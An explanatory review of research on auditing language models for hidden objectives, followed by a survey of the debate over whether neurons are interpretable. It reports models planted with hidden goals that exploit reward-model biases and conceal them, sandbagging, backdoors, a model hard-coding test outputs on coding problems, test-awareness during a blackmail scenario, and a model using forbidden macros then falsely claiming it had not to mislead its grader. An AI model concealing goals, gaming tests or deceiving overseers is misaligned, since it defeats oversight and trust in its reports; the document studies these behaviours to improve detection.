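In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. The objective concerned reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was planted. The model first trained on text that included invented documents about a made-up University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for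 recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

The finished model put chocolate in recipes, asked for tips and broke coding conventions because its objective was to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the planted objective. That suggests a detection probability of 0.75, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.99. All four teams studied the same model, so adding more teams would not have shown whether a different objective is harder to find. The game included no harmless models, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

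People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to auditing agents. These are language models that choose their own tools and follow up on what they find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text, and such text may not exist if a goal arises by accident.

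### Fourteen secrets in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a test by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers, while others, such as giving Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback, appear only in certain situations. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the model not to admit to the behaviour, using one of two methods, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

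The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. The agent could always chat with the model, and some of the extra tools made a large difference:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
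|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote varied prompts. When the agent used the same three techniques without the helper, its success rate fell back to about 35%.

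Tools that read or alter activations did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

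Sparse autoencoders helped considerably in one case. A set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of them, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But with two of the tools with a helper, it succeeded in 15 of 16 without looking inside the model.

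In another case, the agent failed to use the right clue from the autoencoder. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the outputs needed to pass the tests. Features for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

The benchmark also lacks harmless models, and its scoring is lenient. An agent that makes ten guesses about a harmless model will produce ten false positives.

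In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Three of the models were harmless. The auditors classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In a second phase, when they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

### Turning activations into sentences

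A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary words, so it doesn't need a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to make the average of

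‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor will probably get that part wrong.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Copies that started training without preparation produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After further training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The texts still contained made-up details, such as a source that was never mentioned in the original passage about Korean historical records. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

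The verbalizer's main advantage over a sparse autoencoder is that it can describe concepts outside a fixed list of features. Its main drawback is that it may add its own conclusions, because it is a language model, whereas a sparse autoencoder performs a simple calculation. It may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

To test the method, the researchers returned to the model with the made-up Oxford study. They chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the model's training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of audits with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had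 other interpretability tools.

In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer, and used the tool to read the model's activations across that answer. Some of the resulting texts described the chocolate as an example of known reward model biases. The tool's training text did not include the invented documents, but the tool began as a copy of a model that had been trained on them.

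The researchers trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack this advantage. When the researchers used a layer two thirds of the way through, the texts mentioned particular biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

Reading activations was also not always the best method. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training did well without the new tool, because a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost at once. Agents with data from every stage did worse. They mostly searched the later stages, seemingly because they assumed the problem came from there.

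Bayes' rule shows how much an audit with a 15% success rate is worth. Suppose the probability that a model has a hidden goal of this kind is 0.2, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

0.2 × 0.85 / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8) ≈ 0.175

With a 3% chance of success, it would be about 0.195. The new tool made success at least four times as likely, but a failed audit is still weak evidence about whether the model has a hidden goal.

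Repeating an audit would not help much if it kept missing the same things. In the test with 56 models, the agent using only chat found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but rarely found the bias towards Anthropic researchers.

### Tests that a model recognises

The same tool also found something nobody had planted. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the text the verbalizer produced from its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

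To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and turned the activations at those tokens into text. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 texts indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses to a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

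No one can check these figures against what the model represented, so the researchers tested whether the figures changed as expected. The figures rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed the activations in the opposite direction. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

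The percentages are less trustworthy. On the blackmail test, the tool detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the few in which the model mentioned a test.

In any audit that relies on behaviour, if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the audit has not triggered whatever the model would do elsewhere. The results show that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, this is weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real. They don't show that Claude Opus 4.6 refrained from blackmail because it recognised a test.

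### Comparing neurons before and after finetuning

Six months later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model, meaning one trained further on a narrower set of examples, with the same neuron in the original model. They looked at what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so its contribution has a fixed direction that a researcher can try to interpret.

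They applied this to three kinds of finetuned model. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, such as a liking for cats from lists of numbers. Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also built methods that work from the weights, which are especially useful for backdoors because the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger.

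Researchers found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. A neuron involved in a planted behaviour may therefore look ordinary by itself, and an auditor learns more from how it has changed. This requires comparing the model with an earlier version that lacks the behaviour. If a goal formed during the original training, both versions would have it and the comparison might show no difference.

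In the same work, Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which developers sometimes use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that no longer shows such knowledge may still have it.

### Why the success rates may not transfer

Planted goals have usually been added to a model recently. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours in their test through short finetuning runs that left the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. They point out that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually and spread through the model.

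Many planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, also don't require a search, so an auditor can find all 14 behaviours in the test without having to recognise one. The model with the made-up Oxford study is closer to a hidden optimizer, because one motive explains dozens of its habits. But the question in that audit was whether the model knew that it was exploiting reward models, and an agent could answer it without finding any process that compares possible actions.

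Auditors also know what sort of thing they are looking for. The researchers had chosen behaviours that people already worry about, and told the agents that one had been planted. Expectations can strongly affect an audit. Petri's standard scenarios focus on sabotage, and agents that read its transcripts often tested for self-preservation, which agents using only chat almost never did. As a result, the agents that read the transcripts missed some behaviours that ordinary questioning would have revealed.

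Some differences make these tests harder than a real audit might be. The researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental bad habit might admit to it when asked. The auditor was a small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do much better. The success rate also depends heavily on how the secret got into the model. It averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group future models will resemble. A measured success rate is much better than a guess, but it applies to the kind of secret tested, and a hidden optimizer may be a different kind.

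### A plan that nobody planted

The planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from ordinary training. They asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that fit the rhyme and the meaning.

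These features affected what the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Changing the features at other tokens had no effect.

Anthropic wrote that its researchers had guessed that Claude composed verse word by word, without much forethought. The model had been available since October 2024, so it had been planning rhymes for months while they assumed otherwise. Before March 2025, the lack of any report of such planning in this model was therefore very weak evidence that it didn't plan. Even an experiment that altered the right features would have shown nothing if it had altered them at the wrong token. Even with the better tool, the researchers found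 features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and could not tell whether the model had no plan in the others or the tool had failed to detect one.

Planning found in one model may not occur in others. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a search for the same mechanism in much smaller open models, using 8,640 generated lines. Changing features at the line break did not change the rhyme, but making the same changes at the point where the model was choosing the rhyming word did redirect it. The method could therefore change a rhyme in these models, which makes the negative result at the line break much more informative. The models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also began the second line with little planning, and retrieved the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second.

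The evidence on open models is mixed, however. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes experiments that steered models towards a different rhyme. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B often changed earlier words in the line to suit the new ending, which suggests some planning. Size may explain part of the difference between models, though the experiments also used different tests.

The rhyme result shows that a language model can represent a future outcome and work towards it, which a model with a hidden goal would also need to do. But the rhyme plan is not a hidden goal, because it serves the user's request for a couplet and is visible in the finished line. It also concerns only that line, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the model steers its answers to other questions towards rabbits. A hidden goal would influence the model's behaviour across many tasks, as the reward-model objective did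 when it affected both recipes and code.

### From any goal to an undisclosed one

When people first asked whether GPT-3 contained an optimizer, it was unclear whether anything inside a language model pursued goals. Developers now train language models to act as agents, such as the auditors in these tests. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 works toward the goal of finding a secret by forming hypotheses, choosing tools and changing its approach when one fails. Its instructions state the goal, so no one needs to examine its neurons to learn that it pursues one.

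The important question now is whether a model also has an undisclosed goal. Agents plan in order to do what people ask, so finding that an agent plans does not answer that question. An auditor has to work out what the planning is for and whether that differs from the stated task.

In one case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a training task forbade macros, which are named shortcuts for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. Its written output gave no reason for the false declaration, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the natural language autoencoder's text described it as a way to mislead whoever or whatever graded the task. This is evidence of an undisclosed aim within a single task, though not of a goal that lasts across tasks.

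Lindsey now lists monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words among the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Natural language autoencoders can help with this, but they produce about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so running them on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents often produce much longer transcripts, and auditors still have to choose which parts to read.

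## The dispute over whether real neurons are packed, 2023 to 2026

If most neurons in a language model each represent one feature, an auditor can interpret them directly instead of training a second network to find the features. Elhage and colleagues expected in 2022 that real networks would pack several features into some of their neurons, but had shown this only in toy networks. The first clear example from a language model came in 2023. By the end of 2026, several researchers had concluded that such packing is rare. One of them was Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the original example in InceptionV1.

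### Three neurons for "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which can read only a fixed number of neurons. If a probe can distinguish French from other languages using one neuron, that neuron carries the information by itself, but if the probe needs three neurons, they carry it jointly.

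Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 features and found the best evidence of packing in two-word phrases. A model receives "social security" as two tokens and has to combine them into a meaning that neither has alone. For each of 21 such phrases, the researchers found neurons that fired for the phrase but hardly at all when either word was paired with a different one. Each neuron seemed to respond to only one phrase, but when the researchers looked at much more text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "Covenant".

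Three neurons in one layer could together identify "social security". Each also fired for other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but no other phrase activated all three. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 for "social security", while any other phrase makes one neuron output 2 and the other two output 0. The activations sum to 3 for "social security" and 2 for anything else, so a later neuron with a threshold of 2.5 could recognise the phrase. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

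Phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, out of the 2.5 billion that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows.

The weights also suggested packing. In toy models, packed neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Pythia's neurons showed this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to do a single job, such as firing throughout French text or code in the programming language Go.

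This is good evidence that a probe can recover a phrase from shared neurons. But the researchers added up the three activations themselves, and the model may have no later neuron that does the same. They also acknowledged that probes reveal little about causes.

A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove packing either. A model could represent living female soccer players with three neurons, one each for living people, women and soccer, and a probe for such players would need all three. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that neurons can also look polysemantic because a network represents some features nonlinearly rather than as directions.

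### A verb circuit made of neurons

Researchers who traced circuits after 2023 mostly used autoencoder features, because they believed neurons were too mixed to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. (A different team studied word senses in 2016.) One task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

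They ranked the neurons by their influence on this preference, left the most influential ones (the circuit) unchanged, and set the others to their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains. Suppose the full model scores "are" 5 points above "is", and the gap falls to 1 when every neuron is set to its average. If the gap is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. They also set only the circuit's neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

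About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the MLP layer, which mixes the neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap.

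Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including a Texas group and a "say a capital" group. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model output the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

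These results show that neurons are useful for tracing circuits, but a packed network could also have small circuits. "Social security" takes only three neurons even if all three are packed. The verb test also used only four kinds of sentence, and a neuron with ten uses will seem to have one if the test sentences never involve the other nine.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit, even a small one, has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also tested the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8 on verb agreement.

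### The car detector, read again

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, reconsidered the example that had introduced superposition, the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature spread into dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and that the circuit shows ordinary generalization and composition. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

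As in the "social security" experiment, the researchers didn't show that anything later unpacks what was packed, and packing is useful to a network only if something does. But the later studies used other models, so they don't overturn what Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. If a network packs features arbitrarily, an auditor who knows one of a neuron's uses can infer almost nothing about the others. One known use is more informative under recursive generalization, because each new use has some connection to the one it developed from.

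Cammarata blames the design of InceptionV1 for its least readable neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broad categories, such as cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

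This is the strongest part of the argument, because packing predicts that a network with less room will mix unrelated things. But the evidence comes from an image classifier, and the essay presents its general conclusions about neural networks as a working hypothesis.

### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and the two signs can play different roles, so the audits count each sign as a separate "pole". The audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

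Better tools and newer models probably explain part of this increase, but the figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in the audits responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to things like stories of other voyages and the steam engines of the period. The auditing tool flagged some activations as unrelated, but in many of these the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it checked only earlier text. Cammarata counts all of this as one main job with offshoots, while a stricter rater might count several jobs.

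Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and treats them as a rough guide. Gurnee and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It did very well on their test, but fewer than half of its activations came from paper titles, and the rest came from section titles.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make the count depend less on which texts look alike to a rater. They studied neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" that involve similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect.

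AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons and replaced their strong activations with ones predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair. Finally, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were wrong about the neurons' main function.

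A neuron's rare second mode could still go unnoticed. Suppose half of the test passages activate a neuron, and 2% of those do so through a second mode that the description omits. If the judge makes no other mistakes, its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%. Tigges and colleagues report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

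Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in networks being readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want confirmation from other groups. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, had already published their results, and Anthropic's fellowship programme provided further support in November.

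### What a neuron adds

Most studies of polysemantic neurons had examined what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron contributes when it fires, which is a more direct test of whether neurons compute in superposition. In the toy network that computed absolute values, a neuron shared by two features sent its activation to both outputs. A packed neuron in a language model should likewise add two unrelated things to the residual stream.

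Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate each neuron's output into words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

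They also addressed the objection that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An auditor could therefore still read the fact from those neurons, even though no single neuron stores it.

The same work gives a reason to distrust existing labels. An automated description of when the "John" neuron fires doesn't mention John, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed what the neuron does. The lens reports contributions as words, which makes a neuron that adds "John" easy to label. But a neuron that passes on the result of comparing two plans might not correspond to any word, and the lens could overlook or mislabel it.

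### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons a model needs at once. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router chooses which blocks of neurons, or experts, run on each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

That is a small rise, though at the rate in the earlier autoencoder illustration it would be like losing about half the training computation. Tigges and colleagues also say they restored the model's reasoning by bringing back a class of activations they call double-negative, which suggests that removing weak activations had harmed reasoning more than the average loss showed.

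Their figures came from a single model. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In dense models, which have no router, larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same thing happened in all four dense families:

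| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also found that Goodfire's result depends on which neurons one counts. Goodfire's model has another expert, active on every token, that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

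A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends one expert mostly chemistry, the neurons there will respond mostly to chemistry, even if they might respond to other text too. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. According to the reply, this may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

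None of this contradicts the 90% estimate, because the reply counted the neurons that matter but didn't test whether anyone could interpret them. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had only one function. inneratom-ai planned a separate study of labels to test Cammarata's figure.

The count does show how much work an audit would take. At 90 seconds per neuron, the rate assumed for the imaginary audit of GPT-3, a person would need 7,150 hours to look at every neuron that the largest Gemma 3 model uses on one token. Agents are faster, and an auditor can reuse the labels on later tokens, but somebody still has to work out what hundreds of thousands of labelled neurons do together.

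### The channel between the layers

Neurons communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, each of which adds its output along a fixed direction in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of those directions can be at right angles to one another. Even if only a tenth of the neurons contributed something distinct, there would be about eleven directions for every dimension. Linsefors expects packing in the stream, but expects too much noise for it to work in the neurons.

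*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows how a crowded stream affects the connections between units. Researchers trained a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of only 256 dimensions. They calculated the direct effect of each unit on every other, which they call a virtual weight, and got about 331 million of them from 2.9 million parameters.

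One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model should predict "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, so training would never have made it large for its own sake. The researchers attribute it to overlapping directions in the residual stream. It does little harm because other paths through the model outweigh it.

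An auditor who followed the strongest connection would therefore infer a behavior that the model doesn't have. Measuring each weight's effect on the output helps, and removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. But some harmful weights still ranked high, and the helpful virtual weights outnumbered the model's original parameters.

These researchers still regarded neurons as polysemantic, so they used learned features instead. But single-purpose neurons would also have to communicate through the stream, so their connections could be misleading even if every label were correct.

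### What an auditor would gain

Suppose a model contains an optimizer with ten parts scattered at random among its neurons, and an auditor needs to read all ten. If 97% of the neurons are readable, the chance that the auditor can do so is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. If only 30% are readable, the chance is about 0.000006. So if Cammarata is roughly right, the original argument from superposition is much weaker.

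To find an optimizer, an auditor would have to label the neurons and then show that they work together as a search. In the Dallas example, labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital" made sense as steps in a chain of reasoning because Lindsey and colleagues had already found those steps in another model. The auditor would have no such earlier result to work from.

Suppose the optimizer has a 0.5 chance of running on the auditor's inputs, and the auditor has a 0.2 chance of recognising it from its labelled parts. The detection probability is then 0.74 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.07, and finding nothing lowers the probability of an optimizer from 0.2 to 0.188. If the auditor also read the last 3% of the neurons, finding nothing would lower it only to 0.184. If the auditor instead left those neurons unread but raised the chance of recognition to 0.9, finding nothing would lower it to 0.143. At this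 level of coverage, the auditor gains more from understanding how neurons work together than from labelling the remaining ones.

That calculation assumes that the unread neurons are a random sample, but neurons that hold intermediate results of an unfamiliar algorithm could make up a disproportionate share of them. There would be plenty of room for such neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so 3.3 million poles, and 2 to 4% of those is between 65,000 and 130,000, whereas the verb circuit in Llama needed about 200 neurons.

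Rare uses of well-understood neurons are a separate problem, because the unexplained percentage doesn't include them. The auditor would count the Colorado neuron as explained even without knowing about its connection to tornadoes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's two studies, argues that the choice of test prompts matters because researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour nobody expected. Shone and Dunlap had an earlier version of the model to compare. An auditor without one may have only the neurons' labels, which describe what the neurons did on the text somebody chose to run.
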